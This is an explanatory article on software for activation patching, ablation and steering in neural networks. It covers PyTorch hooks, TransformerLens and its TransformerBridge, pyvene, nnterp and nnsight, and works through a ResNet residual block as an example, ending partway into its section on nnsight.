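# Tools for intervening on convolutional, recurrent and multimodal networks in interpretability research

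## What an intervention is, and what software must do to make one

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word or the name of an object. It does this in steps called layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations.

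Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal steps produce its output. One of its main methods is the intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and measures the effect on later computations. Most intervention software was developed around the Transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models. Other designs compute differently, so software for intervening on them has to meet different requirements.

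### Why change a value instead of reading it

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, divide the field's techniques into observing activations, which shows what a model represents, and intervening on them, which shows what the model uses. The two can differ widely, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found in *pyvene*, which describes an intervention library of the same name. They gave the language model Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "Sarah walked because", which it should continue with "she". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the pronoun's gender from the activations at one place in the model, and it scored 100% at almost every place they tried. They also trained an intervention to swap gender between two runs, so that the model would continue a male name's sentence with "she". The intervention worked at fewer places, which means much of what the probe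 picked up made no difference to the model's answer.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with an uninformative value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists zeros, averages, random values and values resampled from other inputs as options. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a unit's activation is usually near 5, setting it to 0 may be as unusual as setting it to 10.

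Ablation also removes too much at once. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that a location should follow, and an ablation can damage any of these. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had when the same model ran on another input, is more selective. The researcher chooses which difference to trace by choosing the second input. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that process the language. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) ranks patching as the main causal technique in the field.

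Steering has the more practical aim of pushing behaviour in a chosen direction by adding something to an activation. Wu and colleagues added the vector for the word "happy" or "sad", scaled by 0.3, at every layer of a small story-writing model, which changed the story's mood. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) describes a closely related method, which finds units whose values predict whether a concept is present in the text and holds them at their typical values for that concept. As few as 3 units could be enough to steer a 345-million-parameter model. When about 200 of a larger model's 414,720 units were held at their values for "bird", its text broke down into repetitions of the word. However, setting such units to zero was not an effective way to remove a concept, so a unit that can produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

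### A worked example

Take a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two hidden units, and its output is 3 times the first plus 1 times the second. On the original input (the clean run) the units take the values (2, 1), and on an altered input (the corrupted run) they take (0, 0), so the outputs are 7 and 0. Now run the altered input again, but set the first unit to 2, its clean value. The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. To put such results on a common scale, researchers compute the share of the lost output that the patch restores:

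recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (6 − 0) / (7 − 0) ≈ 0.86

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Patching only the second unit gives an output of 1 and a recovery of about 0.14. Suppose a third unit had the value 5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, and an output weight of 0. A probe on that unit would tell the two inputs apart perfectly, but patching it would give a recovery of 0.

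The two recoveries add up to 1 here only because the output is a plain sum. If the output were 1 when both units are on and 0 otherwise, restoring one clean value in the corrupted run would leave the output at 0, so neither unit would seem to matter. Putting one corrupted value into the clean run would change the output to 0, so both units would appear to matter. The pattern reverses if either unit alone is enough to switch the output on. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as different experiments. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Even necessity is hard to establish, because some language models contain backup components that compensate when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite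 a measurement in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

A language model has no single output number, so the researcher must choose one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model computes for each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted input, the logit difference is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and this number goes into the recovery formula. Probabilities are a less consistent measure, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the score of "Rome" and look like a partial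 recovery of "Paris". Looking at the two scores separately helps to catch this.

### How the main architectures compute

A convolutional layer works on a grid, usually an image. Its weights form small filters, say 5 by 5. The layer multiplies each pixel in a patch of the image by the matching filter weight, adds up the products, and repeats this with the same weights at every other position. The sums from one filter at all positions make up a channel. With 20 such filters and no padding at the edges, a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 20 channels of 24 by 24 numbers, or 11,520 activations. An intervention can change a whole channel, one position across all channels, or a single activation.

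A recurrent layer processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. At step t it combines the previous state with the new input, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), using the same weights at every step. It retains information about earlier inputs only through h. Changing the state at step 3 alone can alter everything from step 4 onwards, and is a different experiment from changing the state at every step.

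State-space layers also carry a hidden state, but its update is linear in the state: h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t), with output y(t) = C h(t). A, B and C are arrays of weights, which in some newer versions vary with the current input. This linearity lets software compute many steps in parallel. Fast implementations do so inside a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that may return the outputs y but leave the intermediate states inaccessible.

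Transformers handle all positions of a sequence together. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. A stack of blocks then refines these vectors. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information from other positions into each position (in most language models only from earlier ones), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. The whole run can therefore be laid out as a table with one vector for every layer and token. This is part of what makes Transformers convenient to intervene on.

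A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as pictures and text, or camera images and robot movements, and it may combine several architectures. The kind of data a model handles doesn't determine its architecture. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector and sends the vectors through attention and MLP blocks, so a tool that can patch a Transformer language model's blocks needs fairly little change to patch these. A state-space language model also handles text, but it may have no attention for a Transformer tool to attach to.

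### A hook in PyTorch

PyTorch is the Python library on which most intervention tools build. A PyTorch model consists of modules, building blocks such as one convolution layer, each with a function called `forward()` that does the computing. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs each time the model calls a given module. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), hooks work even on modules that somebody else wrote, with no change to their code. The following lines patch one channel of a convolution layer named `conv1`:

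```python
saved = {}

def save(module, args, output):
    saved["conv1"] = output.clone()

def patch(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, 3] = saved["conv1"][:, 3]   # channel 3, all positions
    return output

model.eval()
handle = model.conv1.register_forward_hook(save)
clean = model(clean_image)
handle.remove()

corrupted = model(corrupted_image)

handle = model.conv1.register_forward_hook(patch)
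patched = model(corrupted_image)
handle.remove()
```

The function `save` returns nothing, so PyTorch leaves the layer's output unchanged. The function `patch` returns an array, which PyTorch uses in place of the output for the rest of the run. `save` copies the output with `clone()` because many convolutional networks overwrite a layer's output in place at the next step, which would otherwise change the saved values too. The outputs `clean`, `corrupted` and `patched` supply the three terms of the recovery formula.

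### What the software has to settle

These lines work because `conv1` has an obvious name, runs once per image and returns the value the researcher wants. Often one of these conditions fails. Any intervention tool has to settle five things: how the researcher names the activation, at which call or time step to change it, whether it exists as a readable value, what replaces it, and how to check that the rest of the model is unchanged.

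PyTorch names each module by its path through the modules that contain it. In an example from PyTorch's *Module*, `net_b.net_c.conv` is a convolution inside `net_c`, which is inside `net_b`. Whoever wrote the model chose these names, so the same part can have a different path in every model. A toolkit that uses one set of names for all models therefore needs adapters, code that records which part plays which role. A path also identifies only a module, so the researcher still has to specify a channel, a position or a unit. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three units in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which changed the model's output from "truth" to "lie". To do this, they had to specify entries 394, 5490 and 8929 of the input to `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` at the last position.

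Hooks need more care when a module runs more than once. PyTorch runs a hook after every call, so if a model calls a recurrent layer once per time step, the `patch` function above would overwrite the state at every step. Wu and colleagues write that plain hooks fail on any recurrent or state-space model. Their library keeps a count for each hook and acts only at the step the researcher selected. Their claim seems too strong for a layer that the model calls step by step, since a hook can act at a single step if the researcher adds a counter by hand. The same problem arises when a language model runs again for each new token, and when a model uses one module at two points in a run. PyTorch lists such a module only once by default.

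A counter doesn't help if the value is never exposed, because hooks give access only to a module's inputs and outputs. In a small example network from PyTorch's documentation, the output of `conv1` passes through a function that sets negative numbers to zero. No hook can attach to that function because it isn't a module, but the researcher can catch its result as the input to `conv2`. With a fused kernel, there may be no nearby module where the value appears. The remaining option is to replace the kernel with slower code that writes out each state.

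The choice of replacement value can change the finding. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts to GPT-2 XL in two ways before restoring clean activations. They either added random noise to the vectors of the key words or swapped those words for similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". With noise, the effect of restoring activations peaked clearly near layer 16, among the middle layers that earlier work had linked to factual recall. With swapped words, the peak was hardly visible. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping words instead. Suitable swaps are easy to find for text but less obvious for images.

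Researchers also need to check whether the tool has changed anything else. Some checks are quick. A hook that alters nothing should leave the output exactly as it was, and so should patching a run with its own values. Removing all hooks should restore the original output, as in the small-layer example in PyTorch's guide. If the tool has replaced a fused kernel with slower code, the two versions should agree up to rounding. The `model.eval()` line also prevents an unintended change. In training mode, batch normalization layers, which are common in convolutional networks, update their running averages on each run, so the measurement itself changes the model.

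The opposite failure is a hook that never runs. If a model's code calls a module's `forward()` directly instead of calling the module, PyTorch silently skips the module's hooks. The patched output then equals the corrupted output and the recovery is 0, the same result an irrelevant activation would give. A recovery of 0 is therefore worth checking by overwriting the activation with an extremely large value and seeing whether the output changes.

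## TransformerLens: a toolkit built around one architecture

If all the models under study have the same parts, a toolkit can give each part one name, regardless of each model's own module paths, and a script written for one model will run on the next. Most interpretability software does this with the parts of the Transformer. The history of TransformerLens, the best-known library of this kind, shows why its makers chose this design and how much work it takes to extend it to other architectures later.

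### Garcon, and a public version of it

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic were studying models too large for a single computer, where a notebook with a few PyTorch hooks no longer works. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the server they built instead. The server loads a model across many GPUs and exposes named places inside it, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher attaches a short function to one of these places, much like a PyTorch hook, and the function can also store data between runs. To find the words that activate each unit most strongly, the researchers had the function keep a running top ten while up to millions of texts went through the model, so they didn't have to copy every activation off the server.

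Garcon needed only about 1,000 lines of code because it was built on Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure, which also made it hard to share. Elhage and colleagues called it "very tied to the particular details of our model code" and offered to talk to other labs that wanted to build something similar. They published their description of Garcon together with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, their analysis of how a Transformer's parts combine.

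Neel Nanda, a co-author of both, later left Anthropic to do independent research. He writes in the TransformerLens README that he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Plenty of software could run or train models, but very little helped researchers reverse-engineer them. He wrote the library in 2022, modelled its core features on Garcon, and designed it for GPT-2-style language models. He also wanted to make the field easier to enter, since many of its open problems need only a small model and a notebook.

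Nanda faced a difficulty that Anthropic didn't have. Anthropic's researchers worked with their own company's model code, while most public models come through Hugging Face, whose Transformers library contains separate code for each model family. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, gives an example: the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. Nanda's solution was to write one Transformer, HookedTransformer, and copy every model's weights into it. The following lines patch a single attention head:

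```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, clean = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)

def patch_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3] = clean[hook.name][:, :, 3]   # head 3, all positions
    return z

patched = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", patch_head)])
```

An attention layer usually has several heads, each of which mixes information from the positions in the text using its own weighting. `hook_z` gives access to the heads' results before the layer combines them. This name means the same thing in every model the library supports, so a researcher can repeat the experiment on another model by changing the model name in the line that loads it and, if necessary, the layer and head numbers.

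The weights have a standard layout too. Hugging Face's code for the smallest GPT-2 model keeps the attention input weights of all 12 heads in one array of 768 by 2,304 numbers. HookedTransformer splits them by purpose and by head. For instance, `W_Q`, which helps determine the positions a head draws on, has one 768 by 64 slice for each head. With this layout, a researcher can study what one head does from its weights, without running the model.

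### Weights changed on loading

HookedTransformer also changes the weights as it loads them. Most of the changes exploit layer normalization, a step that many Transformers apply before each attention part and MLP. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector x from every entry, divides by the standard deviation σ, then multiplies each entry by a learned number γ and adds another, β. If x̂ stands for (x − μ)/σ, and the next layer multiplies by weights W and adds a bias b, the two steps together give

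W(γx̂ + β) + b = (Wγ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

For example, if W = 3, γ = 2, β = 1 and b = 0, then W(γx̂ + β) + b = 6x̂ + 3. HookedTransformer stores the 6 and the 3 in place of the original weights, a process the library calls folding. The normalization step then has no learned parameters and only centres and scales its input.

Centring relies on the fact that normalization subtracts the mean. If the residual stream is (5, 3, 1), normalization turns it into (2, 0, −2) before scaling. If a layer also adds (1, 1, 1), the stream becomes (6, 4, 2), but the centred result is still (2, 0, −2). Anything a layer adds equally to all entries therefore has no effect later on, so HookedTransformer removes it from the weights that write to the stream. It treats the model's last matrix similarly, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

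Apart from rounding, this processing should not change the model's predictions, but it does change the activations and sometimes the result of an experiment. One step listed in TransformerLens' migration guide moves the value bias, a constant that every head includes in its result, into the bias of the whole attention layer. Setting a head's result to zero then no longer removes this constant, as it would in the original model, so the same zero ablation can give a different number. Patching from another run or replacing the result with its average gives the same number in both models, because the constant is the same in every run. This is an example of Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that zero has no special meaning for an activation.

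Centring is safe only if every component that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first, and some newer models don't meet this condition. In the decoder version of ModernBERT, the first attention layer reads the stream without normalization. TransformerLens' developers had to switch off both folding and centring for it after measuring the effect on a 17-million-parameter model.

### Methods that need a residual stream

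The folded, centred weights suit a method called direct logit attribution, which splits a prediction into the contributions of individual layers. The final residual stream of a Transformer is a sum,

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where e is the vector of the input token, and a and m are the outputs of each block's attention part and MLP. In the last step, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as a projection into the vocabulary space, the model multiplies this stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so a researcher can multiply each term separately and read off what it adds to a logit.

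Suppose a model has one block, and let u be the unembedding column for "Paris" minus the column for "Rome". If the dot products of u with e, a₁ and m₁ are 1, 6 and −1, and the final normalization divides the stream by 2, the logit difference is (1 + 6 − 1)/2 = 3. The token vector contributes 0.5, attention 3 and the MLP −0.5. With unprocessed weights, the researcher would have to subtract each term's mean and multiply by γ before taking these products.

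The shares describe one run as it happened. If a researcher ablated the attention part, the logit difference would not simply fall by 3, because attention's output is part of the MLP's input and the divisor depends on the whole stream. The method measures only the direct path from a layer to the output, so finding the total effect still requires an intervention.

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream partway through the model, say after block 10 of 24, by the unembedding matrix to show which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining blocks. This is possible because the stream has the same length after every block and each block only adds to what is already there. Dumas credits the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist.

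Neither method works on a plain convolutional network, because each layer's output replaces its input and the size keeps changing. The 20 channels of 24 by 24 numbers in the earlier example don't fit a final layer that takes, say, 500 numbers, and the values that do reach the final layer aren't a sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Many deeper convolutional networks add a block's input to its output, but they usually apply a nonlinear function to the sum and change the number of channels several times, so the contributions don't stay separate until the end. Mamba, a state-space language model, has no attention, but its blocks add their outputs to a residual stream, so both methods work on it at the level of whole blocks.

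The closest equivalent of an attention head in a convolution layer is a channel, which a researcher can patch, as the hook on `conv1` did. But a channel has no weighting over positions to inspect and no counterpart to `W_Q`, so the analyses that usually accompany head patching have no equivalent. Activation patching, ablation and steering need only a value to replace. Toolkits depend on Transformers through the names they use and the methods they package alongside these interventions.

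### What the rewriting cost

Before version 3, each architecture that TransformerLens supported needed its own translation into HookedTransformer. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the project's biggest pain point. Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, writes that support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for particular models kept piling up. At the 2.0 release, the library covered roughly two dozen model families. An appeal on the funding site Manifund asked for $10,000 to pay Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, for two months of work on a replacement. Nanda, who had already funded Meyer for two months, commented that he had often heard complaints about the problem.

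Rewriting a model also means that the researcher studies a copy, though the differences from the original can be very small. In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLPs and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding error can make the router pick a different expert, which makes the error much larger. Even so, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that with Mixtral in half precision, the standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002, which is negligible next to a patch that moves a logit by 1 or 2.

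Mistakes in the copy are more worrying because they can be arbitrarily large. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their Hugging Face behaviour and fixed strange outputs that Bloom models produced when they reused stored results from earlier tokens. Anyone who had patched Bloom in that setting was studying a model that behaved differently from the original. A quick comparison of the two models' logits would have caught this, but it would have required loading both.

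### TransformerBridge

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reverses the arrangement. Its new class, TransformerBridge, loads the original Hugging Face model with its code unchanged and wraps it in the familiar interface, using one adapter for each architecture. The GPT-2 adapter, for example, connects the standard name `embed` to `transformer.wte`. The bridge puts hooks on the input and output of each part under uniform names. `blocks.0.hook_in` is the residual stream entering the first block, and the old name, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, still works as an alias. According to Larson, the release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including Mamba and LLaVA, which takes images as well as text. Version 2 had supported about 200 models. People outside the project can also add adapters without changing the library, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*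 explains.

The bridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old folding and centring. An old script will run on the bridge without an error, but if its attribution code assumes folded weights, it will leave out γ and give wrong contributions.

Even with wrapping, the bridge still copies some of the model's code. To expose values inside attention, it recomputes the attention step in its own code for many models, and that code can be wrong in the same way as before. The commit log of the project's repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records several cases from the summer of 2026. GLM-4.7-Flash encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the vectors that attention compares. The recomputed attention paired the wrong entries, which shifted its output by about 0.005. For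 StarCoder2, compatibility mode shifted log-probabilities by 0.03 without any warning. The developers fixed both errors. For VaultGemma, compatibility mode shifted logits by 9.6, more than enough to change the model's answer, while the raw mode matched the original. When the developers couldn't trace the shift to any change in the weights, they left the comparison out of that model's tests. A researcher who needs exact behaviour should therefore use the default settings if possible, and otherwise compare logits with the unwrapped model.

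Larson described the first release's support for Mamba, which has no attention, as "rough, proof-of-concept". In a June 2026 copy of the README, the TransformerLens developers wrote that their main verification suite didn't cover state-space models because it had "transformer-shaped assumptions". It looked for hooks under Transformer paths, tried to fold layer normalization, and checked for the parts of a Transformer block. Mamba had 81 separate tests, and its outputs matched Hugging Face's bit for bit. The developers planned to extend the main suite if hybrids of attention and state-space layers became a priority or if a user asked.

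That statement is out of date. By September 2026, the TransformerLens README listed both generations of Mamba and several hybrids in the main test suite. The tests compare their outputs with those of the original models, check their hooks and rate the text they generate. The developers skip only the comparison with HookedTransformer, because it never had a Mamba version. The list of supported models had grown to more than 15,000, in over 140 architecture families.

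HyenaDNA, which models DNA sequences with very long convolutions, was the first model on the bridge with neither attention nor a state-space layer. The same repository shows that adding it exposed three assumptions in the general code. The function that saves activations always requested attention weights, and HyenaDNA's code rejected the request. The weight-processing step required a table of position vectors, which HyenaDNA doesn't have. The tests tried to generate text even with models whose adapters marked them as unable to. None of these problems was hard to fix, but nobody had noticed them while every model had attention or a state-space layer.

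RWKV, a recurrent language model, works on the bridge with a more important restriction. Its adapter leaves the recurrence to the original code and puts hooks on the arrays that go into it and on its output. A researcher can therefore change what enters or leaves the recurrence, but has no hook on the state that passes from one token to the next. On two models, of 169 and 430 million parameters, the bridge gave exactly the same outputs as Hugging Face, which shows that the wrapper is faithful but not that it gives access to this state.

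Later adapters extend the bridge to audio and images, mostly by supporting more Transformers. The adapter for NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 wraps an audio encoder derived from Whisper, a speech-recognition Transformer, followed by the language model Qwen2. The project has also tested a few stand-alone vision Transformers and audio-spectrogram Transformers, which apply the same design to patches of a sound's frequency chart. Prisma, a separate library, had earlier adapted HookedTransformer's design to vision Transformers. For Emu3, which reads and produces both text and images, the bridge covers the language model but not the component that converts images to tokens. That component has functions for encoding and decoding but no `forward()`, so a hook has nothing to attach to.

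HyenaDNA uses convolutions, but it still arranges its layers in Transformer-like blocks around a residual stream. An ordinary image classifier has no token embeddings, attention or repeated block of a fixed width. Someone could write an adapter for one, but few of the classifier's components would match the standard roles, so most of TransformerLens's analyses could not run.

### Renaming, and the fast engines of 2026

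Dumas had already shown with nnterp that a toolkit can standardise names without copying a model. nnterp is a thin layer over nnsight, the general intervention library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe. It runs the Hugging Face model through nnsight and renames its modules, so that `h` becomes `layers` and `attn` becomes `self_attn`, for example. The expression `model.layers_output[5]` then returns the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma.

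It also hides differences in what modules return. After an update to Hugging Face's library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain array instead of a tuple, a Python sequence of several results. Code that took the first item of the tuple to get the activations now got only those of the first text in the batch, with no error message. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day. The tests run whenever a model loads and check the shapes of the outputs, whether attention weights sum to 1, and whether an intervention changes the result, which guards against hooks that never run. Dumas presents them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

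nnterp runs the original model code, so its outputs match the original model's. It supports a narrower range of models than nnsight because every model must fit one pattern: token embeddings, a list of layers that each contain attention and an MLP, a final normalization, and an output matrix. Dumas tested more than 50 model variants that fit this pattern and left models with separate encoders and decoders for later. Using the original code instead of a copied implementation made new Transformers much easier to add, but not networks with other components.

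Two newer tools are designed for speed. Both build on vLLM, a program that generates text with large language models quickly and for many users at once. vLLM-Lens reads and steers only the residual stream. It extracted activations from OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, about 8 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, but its developers ran the comparison on the computing cluster for which they had tuned it. Its multi-GPU benchmark covers models with up to a trillion parameters, all of them Transformers.

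*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents the engine behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. The engine offers 34 standard places for reading and changing activations. In Lin's tests, it processed more than 40 times as much text as Hugging Face's code on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin writes that the 34 places work "across all architectures, from GPT2 to Gemma 4", but the announcement names only language models. One of its examples uses Qwen 3.6-27B, which probably isn't a pure Transformer, since TransformerLens loads a larger model from the same series with an adapter for a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. The example covers only the residual stream and attention, so it doesn't show whether the engine can reach anything inside the recurrent layers. Because vLLM is built to serve language models, neither tool gives access to an image classifier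 or a recurrent game-playing agent.

### The case for specialising

Nanda had good reason to focus on Transformers, because he set out to serve people studying language models, and nearly all large language models were and are Transformers. A toolkit built for one architecture can also do things that a general one can't. A plain hook returns an array, and the researcher has to work out which dimension is the head and which is the position. TransformerLens provides that information along with the array. Similarly, nnterp can test that attention weights sum to 1 only because it identifies which numbers are attention weights. A general tool can check that an output has changed, but it has no information about what a correct value looks like.

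Shared names also helped a community to form. A commenter on Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. Callum McDougall, who writes the widely used interpretability course ARENA, called the library invaluable in creating it. Students who learn the hook names from the course can immediately read most of the code in those repositories. If the library had treated every network alike, they would have had to start each exercise by searching through module paths.

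The developers set priorities according to users' requests, which is sensible for a small open-source project. But requests are a poor measure of demand from people who study convolutional networks. They have little reason to ask for support in a library called TransformerLens, and will probably write hooks by hand or pick a general tool. A suite covering state-space models appeared only a few months after the admission about them in the README, which suggests that the obstacle was mainly priority and labour. The same work would achieve less for a convolutional network, because an adapter could supply names and checks but not a residual stream that adds up to the answer.

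## General-purpose tools: reaching one value inside a residual convolutional block

TransformerLens can give every part of a model a standard name because its users mostly study models made of the same parts. General-purpose tools accept any PyTorch network and leave it to the researcher to find the right value in it. All of them can change the output of a convolution layer, but their differences are clearer with a harder target, such as a value that the model computes partway through a function and that has no module of its own.

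### The sum inside a ResNet block

A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional image classifier made of blocks that each add their input to their result. Researchers call this shortcut around a block's layers a skip connection. torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, includes ResNet-18, a small version with 11.7 million weights and eight blocks of a type named BasicBlock. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows what such a block computes. In condensed form:

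```python
out = self.relu(self.bn1(self.conv1(x)))   # first ReLU call
out = self.bn2(self.conv2(out))
out += identity                            # the target
return self.relu(out)                      # second ReLU call
```

`conv1` and `conv2` are convolution layers, and `bn1` and `bn2` are batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel. `relu`, short for rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero. `identity` is the block's input `x`, except in blocks that shrink the image, where `x` first goes through an extra convolution so that the sizes match. The target is the value of `out` after the third line, when it holds the sum of the two branches. For a standard 224 by 224 image, this value in the first block has 64 channels of 56 by 56 numbers, about 200,000 in all.

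The source code confirms three obstacles:

- The addition is a line of Python and not a module, so a hook has nothing to attach to.
- The block has only one ReLU module and calls it twice, so a hook on it runs twice per image.
- The `+=` writes its result over the output of `bn2`. The ReLU, which the block creates with `inplace=True`, then writes its own result over the sum.

The overwriting is the easiest of these to miss because it raises no error and can leave a plausible activation in place of the correct one. Suppose that at one position `bn2` produces −5 and `identity` is 2. The sum is −3, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Each result overwrites the previous one in memory. If a hook on `bn2` stores the output without copying it, the stored value will be −5 when the hook runs but 0 when the researcher looks at it after the run.

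Many experiments don't require access to the sum. Only the ReLU takes the sum as input, and it acts on each number separately. Replacing channel 3 of the sum with its values from another run therefore has the same effect as replacing channel 3 of the block's output with its values from that run, which an ordinary hook on the block can do. Steering can be done at the output of `bn2`, because adding 2 there also adds 2 to the sum.

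Applying the ReLU to the average sum gives a different result from averaging the block's outputs. If the sum is −3 on one image and 1 on another, its average is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The block's outputs on the two images are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A researcher who wants to ablate a channel by setting the sum to its average therefore has to read the sum itself first. The sum is also the last place where the contributions of the two branches, −5 and 2 on the first image, simply add up, because the ReLU turns every negative total into 0.

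### Plain hooks

No module computes the sum, but the ReLU module receives it as input on its second call. PyTorch has a second kind of hook, the forward pre-hook, which runs just before a module and can replace its input. In the following code, `avg` holds the sum's per-channel averages, which the researcher has computed from earlier runs.

```python
block = model.layer1[0]
calls = 0

def reset(module, args):
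    global calls
    calls = 0

def ablate_sum(module, args):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    if calls == 2:
        total = args[0].clone()
        total[:, 3] = avg[3]      # channel 3, all positions
        return (total,)

h1 = block.register_forward_pre_hook(reset)
h2 = block.relu.register_forward_pre_hook(ablate_sum)
ablated = model(image)
h1.remove()
h2.remove()
```

`ablate_sum` changes nothing on the first ReLU call. On the second, it copies the sum, changes channel 3 in the copy and passes the copy to the ReLU. The other hook resets the counter to zero whenever the block starts, so the count is still right if an error interrupted the previous run between the two calls. Each block has its own ReLU module, so calls in other blocks don't affect the count.

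Leaving out the counter raises no error, because both calls receive arrays of the same shape. The function would then also set channel 3 to `avg[3]` before the first ReLU, where the channel means something else. `conv2` would spread this value to all the other channels, and the researcher would measure the effect of two interventions while believing there was only one.

The method also depends on some luck, since the sum happens to go directly into a module and nowhere else. If torchvision's developers had written the ReLU as a plain function, as many programmers do, there would be no second module at which to intercept the value. If two later steps used the sum, the researcher would have to replace it at both, and both would have to be modules.

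Editing the model's code avoids this dependence. A researcher can add a module that returns its input unchanged, pass the sum through it and attach a hook there. HookedTransformer does this throughout, with a class named HookPoint. The approach works for any value the Python code computes, but it requires editing a copy of every architecture.

### pyvene: a description instead of a function

pyvene, the library that Wu and colleagues describe, also relies on hooks, but its users don't write them. They describe the intervention in a small table of settings:

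```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
```

pyvene works out which module the layer and component refer to and attaches two kinds of hooks. A getter copies an activation, and a setter writes one. When the researcher runs the model, they supply a base input, one or more source inputs, and the positions to exchange. pyvene first runs each source input while the getters store the required values, then runs the base input while the setters write them in. `VanillaIntervention` replaces the old value. Other types add a vector, insert zeros or only collect values for training a probe, and some contain weights that the researcher can train.

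Because the description of an intervention is data, a researcher can save it to a file and publish it with the model on Hugging Face, and others can load the intervention without reading the code behind it. Combined interventions are also shorter to write this way. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the activations of two words after an early block. They took the replacement for "capital" from a run on "The language of Spain is" and the one for "Spain" from a run on "The capital of Italy is". "Italian" was then among the five most likely next words, as one would expect for the prompt "The language of Italy is".

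In the ResNet block, pyvene can write only to the input or output of a module, as with any hook. The residual sum is the input to the second ReLU call, but the block calls the same ReLU module twice, so the library would still need to tell the calls apart. Its counter for selecting one time step of a recurrent network could in principle do this. Wu and colleagues list convolutional networks among the models that pyvene supports, but their worked examples use language models and a small recurrent network. Standard names such as `block_output` also work only if someone has defined them for the model. For one value in one image classifier, a hand-written hook is probably less work.

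### nnsight: from a recorded graph to a waiting thread

nnsight comes from the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that runs large models for outside researchers. In nnsight, the user opens a block of code with `model.trace(...)` and writes the intervention inside it, as if the activations were already there. This style has stayed the same since 2024, but the mechanism beneath it has changed.

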